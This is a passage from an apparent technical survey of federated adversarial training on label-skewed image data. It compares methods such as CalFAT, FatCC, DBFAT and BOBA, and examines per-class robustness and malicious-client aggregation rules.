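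Chen and colleagues prove that calibrated client models converge to the same parameters as the clients' data grows, so the variance between clients goes to zero. The proof assumes that each client's data is enough to identify the shared parameters. A client with no examples of dogs has no data that determines the "dog" output, so the result doesn't properly cover classes that are missing rather than rare.

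The measurements are more encouraging than the theory. In Chen and colleagues' one-pass unlearning test, described earlier, one client had no images of cars, frogs, horses, ships or trucks. After one pass with FedGAIRAT, an uncalibrated method, the model classified none of the clean test images in those five classes correctly. After one pass with CalFAT, it classified between 43% and 80% of them correctly, depending on the class, and between 17% and 42% under 20-step PGD. However, CalFAT was less accurate than FedGAIRAT on deer (57% against 77%), and this client held all the training images for that class.

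### CalFAT's gains mostly disappear under AutoAttack

The main CIFAR-10 experiment used five clients, a Dirichlet partition with β = 0.1, a small convolutional network and 150 rounds of one local pass each. FedPGD combines plain PGD training with FedAvg. The scores are means over five runs.

| CIFAR-10, β = 0.1 | FedPGD | CalFAT | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 46.96% | 64.69% | 17.7 |
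| FGSM (one step) | 28.70% | 35.03% | 6.3 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 26.74% | 31.12% | 4.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 24.38% | 24.69% | 0.3 |
| AutoAttack | 22.47% | 22.91% | 0.4 |

CalFAT's gain over FedPGD shrinks as the attack gets stronger. CalFAT classifies many more unaltered images correctly, but AutoAttack removes nearly all of that lead. About 48% of the images that FedPGD classifies correctly without an attack are still classified correctly under AutoAttack, compared with about 35% for CalFAT.

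The Carlini-Wagner attack and one part of AutoAttack maximise a difference between logits, while ordinary PGD maximises the cross-entropy loss. Some of CalFAT's gain under PGD may therefore come from making that loss harder for PGD to maximise, rather than from real robustness. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

On IID data, CalFAT scored 74.23% on clean images and 44.68% under PGD. Moving to the skewed partition lowered clean accuracy by 28.9 points for FedPGD and 9.5 for CalFAT, so calibration removed about two thirds of the clean loss. Under PGD, the loss was 15.4 points for FedPGD and still 13.6 for CalFAT. Correcting for class frequencies therefore repairs mainly the clean loss, even though the earlier evidence that skew often takes similar shares of clean and robust accuracy fits the idea that class frequencies cause both losses.

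The same thing happens on other datasets. This table gives CalFAT's lead over the best of six other methods on each measure, in points.

| Dataset | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11.3 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| SVHN | 25.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| 12-class ImageNet subset | 15.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Even CalFAT's small lead under AutoAttack is uncertain. Chen and colleagues also tested on CIFAR-10 at three other skew levels, and two of their tables list different AutoAttack scores for what appears to be the same CalFAT model, although the clean and PGD scores match.

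| AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalFAT, comparison of methods | 25.66% | 26.32% | 26.84% |
| CalFAT, test of its loss functions | 20.35% | 22.96% | 23.21% |
| FedPGD | 21.28% | 24.92% | 23.64% |

With the higher scores CalFAT beats FedPGD at every level, and with the lower ones it loses at every level. At β = 0.05 the lower score is more plausible, because the higher one exceeds CalFAT's 23.55% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, and AutoAttack should be at least as strong. (FedPGD's AutoAttack score at that level has the same oddity, by half a point.)

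Most of CalFAT's benefit comes from its calibrated training loss rather than its calibrated attack. Adding only the loss to FedPGD raised its clean accuracy to 63.91% and its PGD accuracy to 30.72%, close to the full method. At β = 0.05, using an uncalibrated attack in CalFAT lowered PGD accuracy from 29.49% to 27.59%, while using the ordinary loss lowered it to 20.55%. So the narrower, calibrated attack doesn't seem to hurt, at least on a Dirichlet partition.

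CalFAT also does better when clients train only on attacked images. Its accuracy under PGD was 31.19% with all training images attacked and 21.08% with half attacked, as in the transformer experiments.

CalFAT seems to help a larger network more. With a ResNet-18, it reached 47.85% accuracy under PGD, 9.6 points above the best alternative, but Chen and colleagues give no AutoAttack score for that network. Every method does worse with more clients. With 100 clients, CalFAT had a clean accuracy of about 41%, compared with 24% for the next-best method, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 12.51%, only 2.5 points better than always predicting the same class.

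### Three baselines that had probably collapsed on SVHN

On SVHN, CalFAT beat FedPGD by 65 points in clean accuracy and 22 points under PGD. But FedPGD had probably collapsed like MixFAT, which seems to have classified almost every image as a 1. FedPGD's clean accuracy was 19.55%, close to the share of 1s in the test set (nearly a fifth), and its accuracy under FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and BIM (an iterated form of FGSM) stayed between 19.33% and 19.68%. AutoAttack lowered it to 13.64%.

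FedMART, another adapted method, shows the same pattern, with 19.85% accuracy on clean images. Comparing CalFAT with any of the three mainly shows that CalFAT trained successfully and they didn't. FedGAIRAT is a better comparison because it learned the task, reaching 58.41% accuracy on clean images. CalFAT's accuracy was 5.0 points higher than FedGAIRAT's under PGD and 0.9 points higher under AutoAttack.

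### FatCC: scaling the logits and sharing average features

*Logit Calibration and Feature Contrast for Robust Federated Learning on Non-IID Data* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each class's logit by a weight, whereas CalFAT adds a term to it. If a class makes up a share $p$ of the current batch, its weight is $a(1-p)^b$, with $a$ = 10 and $b$ = 5 on CIFAR-10. On a client with two equally common classes, the weight is about 0.31 for each of those classes and 10 for each of the eight absent classes.

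Multiplying a logit, unlike adding to it, has an effect that depends on the logit's sign. If an absent class has a logit of −0.5, it counts as −5 in the loss, so training barely lowers it further. If the logit is +0.5, it counts as +5, and training pushes it down much harder than ordinary training would. The scheme therefore drives the logits of absent classes just below zero and then changes them little.

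FatCC's other half, feature contrast, gives clients some information about classes they lack. Each client averages the features of its attacked images for each class and sends these averages to the server, which averages them across clients. In the next round, each client trains the features of its images to point towards the shared average for their own class and away from the averages for other classes. A client with only cats and ships learns to keep its cat features away from the dog average, which comes from other clients.

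FatCC combines calibration and contrast. With five clients, a Dirichlet partition of 0.5 and a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, it raised accuracy from FedPGD's 19.42% to 27.20% under 40-step PGD, and from 17.74% to 20.78% under AutoAttack. Averaged over five attacks, accuracy was 18.99% for FedPGD, 23.05% with contrast alone, 24.13% with calibration alone and 25.38% with both.

However, FatCC gained slightly more under AutoAttack on IID data (4.2 points) than on skewed data (3.0 points). Each class makes up about a tenth of an IID batch, so all logits are multiplied by about 5.9, which can't correct imbalance. Such a factor makes the softmax sharper and the gradients larger, and may simply speed up slow training. Qiao and colleagues' tuning results also suggest this. With $b$ = 5, raising $a$ from 1 to 10 increased clean accuracy from 18.94% to 43.10%, even though it multiplies all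 logits by the same amount and so doesn't change the balance between classes. A fair test would multiply FedPGD's logits by the same constant factor.

### DBFAT: fragile images and a pull towards the global model

The DBFAT method of Zhang and colleagues gives more weight to images near the decision boundary, meaning those that an attack can flip in a few steps. If image $i$ in a batch of $m$ needs $d_i$ PGD steps before the model misclassifies it, its weight is

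$$\rho_i = 1 - \frac{d_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} d_j}$$

In a batch of any normal size, these weights are almost equal. For example, if half the images in a batch of 128 need one step and half need ten, the weights are 0.999 and 0.986. Surprisingly, removing the weights still lowered average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 27.80% to 25.89%. The batches may have been very small, or the experiments may have used a different scaling from the one in the formula.

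The second part of DBFAT, which is more relevant to missing classes, penalizes differences between the client's probabilities on an attacked image and the global model's probabilities on the clean image. If the global model gives a cat picture a 5% chance of being a dog, the penalty pulls the client's probability towards 5%, while the ordinary loss pulls it towards zero. Removing this penalty lowered robust accuracy by about one point.

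Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. On skewed data, DBFAT reached 21.20% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 8.63% for plain PGD training. Plain PGD training had nearly collapsed, with a clean accuracy of 15.27%, although it reached 46.84% in another of their comparisons, apparently in a similar setting. The best competitor, AVMixup, which trains on blends of clean and attacked images, reached 19.43% under AutoAttack and trailed DBFAT by 2.8 points under 20-step PGD.

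### PGD gains and AutoAttack gains compared

CalFAT, FatCC and DBFAT all gain less under AutoAttack than under PGD, but the difference varies a lot.

| Comparison on skewed CIFAR-10 | Clean gain | PGD gain | AutoAttack gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalFAT over FedPGD, 5 clients | 17.7 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| FatCC over FedPGD, 5 clients | 19.2 | 7.8 | 3.0 |
| DBFAT over PGD training, 100 clients | 37.0 | 14.0 | 12.6 |
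| DBFAT over AVMixup, 100 clients | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

DBFAT keeps most of its gain over plain PGD training because the PGD-trained model barely worked. FatCC's gain also depends heavily on the baseline. FedALC, an earlier calibration method by Qiao and colleagues, reached 20.13% under AutoAttack in the same experiment, so FatCC improved on it by only 0.65 points.

A change to training can improve results under PGD but worsen them under AutoAttack. When Chen and colleagues replaced FedAvg with SCAFFOLD, FedPGD gained 0.7 points under PGD and lost 2.2 under AutoAttack, while CalFAT gained 1.8 and lost 1.0. Someone who tested only with PGD would have chosen the less robust model in both cases. The AutoAttack losses also conflict with the SFAT experiments, where SCAFFOLD improved plain FAT under both attacks.

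### FedDynAT: fewer local passes as training goes on

FedDynAT, from Shah and colleagues, changes how long clients train between averages. Long local training makes early progress fast, but it does damage later, when the clients' adversarial examples have become specific to their own data and models. FedDynAT therefore starts with many local passes per round and reduces them on a schedule:

$$E_t \approx E_0\,\gamma^{\lfloor t/F \rfloor}$$

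With $E_0$ = 50, $\gamma$ = 0.5 and $F$ = 5, clients start with 50 passes per round, and the number halves every five rounds, to 25, then about 12, reaching a single pass after about 30 rounds. FedDynAT also uses FedCurv, a penalty that discourages a client from changing parameters that matter to other clients.

With five clients on skewed CIFAR-10 and a limit of 50 rounds, FedDynAT reached 35.3% under 10-step PGD, compared with 27.8% for FedAvg with a fixed number of passes. FedDynAT's schedule without FedCurv reached 34.8%, so the schedule accounts for nearly all of the gain.

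But the gain is mostly in speed. With a limit of 100 rounds, the scores were 35.9% and 35.0%. FedAvg with one pass per round reached 36% after 800 rounds. FedDynAT therefore saves a lot of communication but doesn't make the final model more robust. It would also help little in a federation that already makes one pass per round, as in the transformer experiments. Since every client in this experiment had some images of every class, the result doesn't show how the schedule performs when classes are missing.

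### EFAT: sharing attacked public images

In *Ensemble Federated Adversarial Training with Non-IID data*, Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2021) propose EFAT, a method in which clients train on each other's attacks. The server pretrains the model on a labelled public dataset and sends each client part of that dataset. Each client uses its own model to attack its public images and exchanges the attacked images with the other clients. It then trains on its private images, its own attacked images and those from the other clients. Because the clients' models differ, their attacks differ too, so each client trains against more kinds of attack than its own model would generate.

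On a CIFAR-10 split where most clients had about two classes, EFAT raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 59.80% to 68.43%. These numbers are far higher than any others in this field because the attack was black-box, meaning the attacker computed the changes to the images on a different model and relied on them to work on the target too. In federated learning every client receives the model's parameters, although Luo and colleagues justify the black-box test by saying that attackers normally don't know them.

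The experiment is also weak evidence about the effect of missing classes. EFAT's score was almost the same on a nearly IID split (68.35%), and even the baseline's clean accuracy stayed at about 73% however skewed the data was. The public images are evenly spread over the classes, so clients that train on them aren't really missing any class. Similarly, in an experiment by Dang and colleagues, a shared set of images kept a model from failing when each client held only one class.

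### Newer methods bring in knowledge from outside the client

Reweighting a client's own data can't supply classes that the client has never seen. FedCART, one of several recent methods that get around this, was presented by Qin and colleagues at the 2026 CVPR computer-vision conference. Its server retrains the classifier, the network's last layer, on the same number of synthetic features for every class. These features imitate the vectors that the layer normally receives, so the server needs no images for this step.

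Retraining the head on synthetic features addresses the problem that calibration leaves open. The head trains on cats and dogs together, even if no client has both, so it can learn to separate all 45 pairs of classes. Retraining also changes the layer where the conflict between clients starts, but it can't repair the earlier layers. If an attack can move a cat's features to where the dogs' features lie, no head can separate the two, so the clients still have to learn features that resist such attacks. If the synthetic features imitate only clean images and not attacked ones, the head may also put its boundaries too close to the clean features.

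*FAML*, in the findings track of the same conference, reports robustness with a single adversarially trained client. That would greatly reduce the computation FAT needs, because the other clients would avoid the extra gradient computations for PGD. Under a 2-class partition, transferring robustness would be hard because the one client could train against attacks on only two of the ten classes, so the partition matters as much as the score when judging a single-client result. An older method with a similar aim, FedRBN, passes robustness from clients with enough compute for adversarial training to those without it. It didn't help with label skew in Chen and colleagues' comparison, where it scored 21.33% under AutoAttack and FedPGD scored 22.47%.

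Distillation work from 2025 uses a pretrained model as a teacher, and each client's model learns to match the teacher's probabilities as well as the labels. If the teacher gives class $c$ a probability of $t_c$ and the client's model gives it $p_c$, the derivative of the distillation loss with respect to that class's logit is $p_c - t_c$. The push on an absent class's logit therefore stops when $p_c$ reaches $t_c$, instead of only at zero. DBFAT's penalty has a similar effect, but its teacher is the current global model, which label skew has already damaged. A pretrained teacher doesn't have that weakness, provided that it knows the classes in question. However, if a good model for all ten classes already exists, there is less reason to train a federated one, unless the aim is a smaller or more robust model.

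### Skew between clients and imbalance in the pooled data

A client can have few or no examples of a class because other clients hold them or because the class is rare everywhere. These are different problems, but the client's own data can look the same in both cases. Here is an invented example with two clients and two classes.

| | Client A | Client B | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skew only | 900 cats, 100 dogs | 100 cats, 900 dogs | 1,000 cats, 1,000 dogs |
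| Imbalance only | 900 cats, 100 dogs | 900 cats, 100 dogs | 1,800 cats, 200 dogs |
| Both | 1,000 cats, 0 dogs | 800 cats, 200 dogs | 1,800 cats, 200 dogs |

Client A has the same data in the first two rows. In the first row, its model and client B's are biased in opposite directions, so averaging them can cancel some of the bias. In the second, the clients' models share a bias towards cats, and averaging them does not reduce it. Methods that rely on differences between clients, such as FedWAvg, do not correct this shared bias.

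CalFAT makes the same correction on client A in both rows because it uses only the local frequencies. The correction removes the bias toward cats, but it can't make up for having only 200 dogs to learn from. FedCART's balanced features have a similar limit, since synthetic dogs can contain only what the real dogs and the rest of the model provide. The correction may also be unwanted if cats really are nine times as common where the model will be used, because a model that treats both classes as equally common will then make more mistakes overall.

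CIFAR-10's classes are all the same size, so the experiments on it test skew between clients without imbalance in the pooled data, apart from any chance differences when an experimenter uses only part of the dataset. The results don't show how the methods would do when a class is rare across all clients, such as a disease that is rare at every hospital in a group.

### What clients have to reveal

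The methods also differ in how much a client must send in addition to its model.

| Method | What clients also send | What else the method needs |
|---|---|---|
| CalFAT | nothing | nothing |
| DBFAT | nothing | nothing |
| FedDynAT | one importance value per parameter (nothing with the schedule alone) | about twice the upload for FedCurv |
| FatCC | the average features of each class they hold | nothing |
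| EFAT | attacked versions of public images | a labelled public dataset |

In CalFAT's algorithm, each client counts its own classes and uses the counts only in its own loss, so they never leave the client. Qiao and colleagues nevertheless write that CalFAT may conflict with the privacy constraints of federated learning because it uses class probabilities. FatCC reveals more, because each client sends the server an average feature vector for each of its classes. This shows the server which classes the client has, and if a class has only one image, the average is that image's own feature vector. Qiao and colleagues consider the averages safe because they come from two rounds of averaging, but the server does the second round after receiving each client's own averages.

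EFAT's clients send no private images, but the attacks they send to other clients depend on models trained on private data. FedCART's server needs something to base its synthetic features on, and any class-by-class description of them would raise the same privacy concern as FatCC's averages. Distillation need not reveal anything more if each client has its own copy of the teacher.

Class counts may be hard to hide in any case. Under the ordinary loss, a client with no dog images only lowers the bias of its "dog" output, while under CalFAT it hardly changes that bias. A server that sees each client's head separately could often guess from these changes which classes the client is missing. Secure aggregation would prevent that. CalFAT and DBFAT should work with it unchanged under FedAvg, because the server then needs only the weighted sum of the clients' models.

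## Is the global model equally robust for every class and against every participant?

The global model is probably not equally robust for every class or against every participant. Even when one machine holds all the data, adversarial training leaves some classes far more robust than others, and label skew is likely to widen the gap. Nobody seems to have published robust accuracy by class when each client holds only k classes, so the size of the gap in that setting is unknown. Participants are also better placed to attack the model than outsiders, because each receives a copy of it. The rules that protect training from malicious clients can also exclude an honest client that is the only one holding a class.

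### Cats are harder to defend than cars

In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a PreAct-ResNet18 centrally on CIFAR-10, whose classes are all the same size, and tested it with PGD at 8/255. The table shows the two hardest and the two easiest classes.

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, ordinary training | 88.7% | 90.0% | 98.2% | 96.5% |
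| Clean accuracy, adversarial training | 65.2% | 73.1% | 93.9% | 93.6% |
| Robust accuracy, adversarial training | 17.3% | 33.6% | 65.7% | 59.2% |

The accuracy gap between cats and cars is about 10 points after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it is 29 points on clean images and 48 points under attack. The average robust accuracy of 43.6% describes neither class well. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found similar gaps between classes across many datasets, networks and optimisers, and that adversarial training seems to widen them. It attributes the gaps partly to some classes sharing features, which makes those classes easy to confuse.

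Xu and colleagues use a simple model to show that the wider gap need not be a by-product of lower average accuracy. In the model, two classes have bell-shaped distributions, and the harder class is more spread out. For a linear classifier, an attack of size ε has the same effect as moving each class's centre towards the other by ε. The best boundary for the moved centres lies closer to the harder class, so the classifier assigns more points to the easier one.

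In a one-dimensional example, the easy class has mean −2 and standard deviation 1, the hard class has mean +2 and standard deviation 2, and the attacker can move a point by 0.5. The error rates follow from the normal distribution.

| | Best boundary without attack (−0.34) | Best boundary under attack (−0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy class, clean error | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Hard class, clean error | 12.1% | 14.9% |
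| Easy class, robust error | 12.3% | 7.8% |
| Hard class, robust error | 17.9% | 21.5% |
| Average robust error | 15.1% | 14.6% |

Adversarial training lowers the average robust error by half a point here, but it makes the hard class less robust than ordinary training does.

Xu and colleagues propose limiting how far any class's error may exceed the average, partly by reweighting the classes. *GF-Score* (2026) lists several later methods, including one that adapts the strength of the training attack to each class. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* reports that adjusting the class weights lowered overall accuracy or robustness. A federation has the additional problem that the server usually has no test images of its own. If one client holds all the cat images, the server has to rely on that client to find out how robust the model is on cats.

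### What an average can hide

There is little evidence on individual classes in federated adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues show that robust accuracy on a single client falls from common to rare classes. Chen and colleagues measure per-class results on client models after one local pass, before the server merges them. The transformer experiments report only averages over all ten classes.

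The next example uses invented robust accuracies, in per cent, to show how a new aggregation rule could look like an improvement even though it removes a class.

| | Plane | Car | Bird | Cat | Deer | Dog | Frog | Horse | Ship | Truck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 28 | 36 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 14 | 20 | 24 | 30 | 26 | 21 |
| New rule | 35 | 46 | 15 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 24 | 28 | 36 | 34 | 25 |

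With 1,000 test images per class, the model trained with the new rule correctly classifies 480 more images under attack across nine classes, but it misclassifies all 80 cats that the old model got right. Average accuracy under attack rises by four points, about as much as the gains reported for FedWAvg and SFAT. Reporting the lowest class accuracy next to the average would reveal the loss on cats without further attacks, since the experimenter has already attacked every test image.

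When each client holds only a few classes, differences in robustness between classes become differences between clients. Even if a federated model matched the centrally trained one above, a client with only cats and dogs would get about 25% robust accuracy on data like its own, while a client with only cars and ships would get about 62%.

Published results for federated adversarial training (FAT) show that robustness varies between clients. Kim, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested the global model on each client's own test data. On four datasets, FAT's average robust accuracy ranged from 10.6% to 51.6%, with a standard deviation across clients of 4 to 11 points. In the two cases with the largest spread, the standard deviation was 11 and 10 points for robust accuracy, but 6 and 8 points for clean accuracy. Part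 of the spread is sampling noise. If a client has 250 test images, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 3 points at a robust accuracy of 43%.

*FUSE* (2026), which deals with malicious clients rather than adversarial examples, reports accuracy for the 10% of clients on which the model does worst. FAT experiments could use the same measure, although with five clients it would be the accuracy of the worst one.

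### Attacks made on another client's model

A participant can attack the global model with full knowledge of its parameters, the same knowledge that PGD and AutoAttack evaluations normally use. If all clients use the same global model, differences between their data don't protect them from one another's attacks.

Those differences can matter when clients keep models of their own. Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, studied a client that makes adversarial examples on its own local model and uses them against another client's model, which it can't see. They measured the difference between two clients' data by adding up the differences in class shares:

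$$D = \sum_c \big|p_A(c) - p_V(c)\big|$$

Here $p_A(c)$ and $p_V(c)$ are the shares of class $c$ in the attacker's and the victim's data. $D$ is close to 0 for IID clients. It is 1 for two clients that each hold four equally common classes and share two of them. Its maximum is 2, for clients with no class in common.

On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, attacks transferred less well as $D$ grew. The rank correlations were moderate, above 0.4 on one dataset and above 0.5 on the other, so a client's classes only roughly predict whose attacks will work on it. Attacks also succeeded less often when the two models' parameters were further apart.

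A theorem by Xiong and colleagues offers less support than the experiments do. It gives an upper limit on the difference between the two clients' losses, so it could show that similar clients are exposed to each other's attacks, but not that dissimilar clients are safe. As printed, the theorem also adds up the differences in class shares without taking absolute values, and that sum is always zero because each client's shares add up to one.

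The defence combines adversarial training with an input filter that splits each image into components by singular value decomposition. The client learns which components to weaken. The next table shows accuracy under BIM attacks generated using another model. VGG11 and WRN-28 are convolutional networks, and the skewed data comes from a Dirichlet partition.

| | FAT, IID | FAT, skewed | Defence, skewed |
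|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 84.22% | 49.00% | 53.59% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28 | 80.94% | 47.38% | 56.45% |
| SVHN, VGG11 | 54.13% | 32.90% | 36.30% |
| SVHN, WRN-28 | 60.43% | 25.70% | 28.82% |

The defence improves on FAT by 3 to 9 points on skewed data, and by 1.1 to 9.3 points against three other transferred attacks. This recovers only a small part of what FAT loses to skew. On CIFAR-10, skew lowers FAT's accuracy under attack by about 34 to 35 points and its clean accuracy by 7 to 11 points.

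This loss seems to conflict with the finding that attacks transfer less well between dissimilar clients, but skewed data probably makes the trained models so much less robust that even a poorly matched attack works. The number of local passes may also have affected the comparison, since clients made three per round on skewed data and one on IID data. Xiong and colleagues used Dirichlet parameters of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 but don't state which one produced these results.

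All of these scores come from transferred attacks, so they don't measure how well the defence would work against a participant who attacks the defended model directly, which is the harder test.

### An honest client can look like an attacker

Many defences against poisoning by malicious clients compare the clients' updates and discard or weaken the unusual ones. This works when honest clients have similar data. Under a k-class partition, honest updates differ widely, and the only client with a given class may send the most unusual update.

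*FLTrust*, which gives zero weight to any update whose cosine with the server's own update is negative, shows how this can happen. Suppose the global model currently gives every image a probability of 0.20 for "cat", 0.20 for "ship" and 0.075 for each of the other eight classes. The server trains on balanced data, and one client has equal numbers of cats and ships. A gradient step changes each class's bias in proportion to the class's share of the data minus its predicted probability:

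| Class | Server's step | Client's step |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10 | 0.50 − 0.20 = +0.30 |
| Ship | 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10 | 0.50 − 0.20 = +0.30 |
| Each other class | 0.10 − 0.075 = +0.025 | 0 − 0.075 = −0.075 |

The two steps point in opposite directions, so their cosine is −1. Unless the rest of the network changed this, FLTrust would drop the honest client's update. That would be reasonable for the biases alone, because the model already predicts cats and ships too often. But it would also discard what the client learned in that round about recognizing cats and ships under attack. FLTrust may accept the client's updates again once the model predicts cats and ships too rarely.

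The formal guarantee for FLTrust doesn't cover clients that hold only a few classes, because it assumes that every client's data and the server's data are independent samples from the same distribution.

In *BOBA*, Bao and He (2022) measured the damage such rules do when there are no attackers. They divided MNIST and CIFAR-10 among 100 honest clients using McMahan and colleagues' method, which gives most clients about two classes. For each rule, they recorded overall accuracy and the largest drop in any one class's accuracy compared with plain averaging.

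| Rule, with no attackers | MNIST accuracy | Largest class drop, in points | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Largest class drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 90.7% | – | 70.2% | – |
| Krum | 42.4% | 93.9 | 32.6% | 80.8 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 64.7% | 75.4 | 19.7% | 81.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 89.3% | 20.1 | 69.7% | 9.4 |
| Geometric median | 90.2% | 6.1 | 69.9% | 4.1 |
| BOBA | 90.5% | 4.5 | 69.6% | 2.6 |

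Krum selects the single update closest to its neighbours, so it seldom chooses a client with rare classes. Multi-Krum selects several updates. On MNIST, it lowers overall accuracy by only 1.4 points, but accuracy on one class falls by 20 points. These are clean accuracies after ordinary training, so the corresponding loss of robustness could be larger or smaller.

The geometric median gives every update some weight, which protects rare classes but also lets attackers influence the global model. When Bao and He added 15 malicious clients, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 42.0% under the worst of three attacks, compared with 54.8% for multi-Krum and 68.2% for BOBA.

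BOBA avoids much of the conflict by using the structure of label skew. If clients take one gradient step per round, each client's expected gradient is a mixture of one gradient per class, weighted by the client's class shares. The server computes those class gradients from a few labelled images (20 per class in these experiments) and estimates each client's mixture. An update from a client with only cats fits such a mixture, while an update that fits only with a strongly negative share of some class looks malicious. The same reasoning should apply to FAT when clients take a single local step per round, but not when they take many.

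Even BOBA's guarantee doesn't cover a class that only one client has. It requires that the class gradients can still be reconstructed after some honest clients are left out, and if the only client with horses is left out, the horse gradient can't be reconstructed. With ten classes and $f$ malicious clients, the guarantee also requires at least $10 + 2f$ clients, so it can't apply to a five-client federation even when every client is honest.

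Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, cite a similar but more general limit from earlier work. The tolerable share of malicious clients is at most $1/(2+B^2)$, where $B$ describes how quickly the differences between honest clients' gradients grow with the average gradient. The limit is one half when $B = 0$ and one fifth when $B^2 = 3$. (Here "adversarially robust" refers to malicious clients that send arbitrary updates, not to adversarial examples.) For regression, they show that larger batches make $B$ small, but an error due to real differences between honest clients remains however much data they have.

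### Malicious clients in adversarial training

Kim and colleagues tested FAT with aggregation rules of this kind and found that a few malicious clients could undo much of the model's robustness, despite most of the practical defences, while its accuracy on unaltered images stayed high. They note that the coordinate-wise median blocks the attack but converges poorly when clients' data isn't IID. It is also one of the rules that did the most damage to individual classes in Bao and He's experiments. So for this defence at least, protecting FAT from malicious clients conflicts with protecting rare classes.

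FedWAvg doesn't help, although it also uses cosine similarity. It compares only the classification heads, so a client can leave its head unchanged, corrupt the other layers and still get a cosine of 1. If the other four clients had cosines of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.90, that client would receive a weight of 0.28 at q = 10, more than the 0.20 it would get from FedAvg with equal amounts of data. The cosine also ignores length, and unlike FLTrust, FedWAvg doesn't rescale updates, so a very large change to the model enters the average at full size.

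SFAT has a different weakness. Its server relies on the losses that clients report, so a malicious client could gain extra weight by reporting a very low loss.
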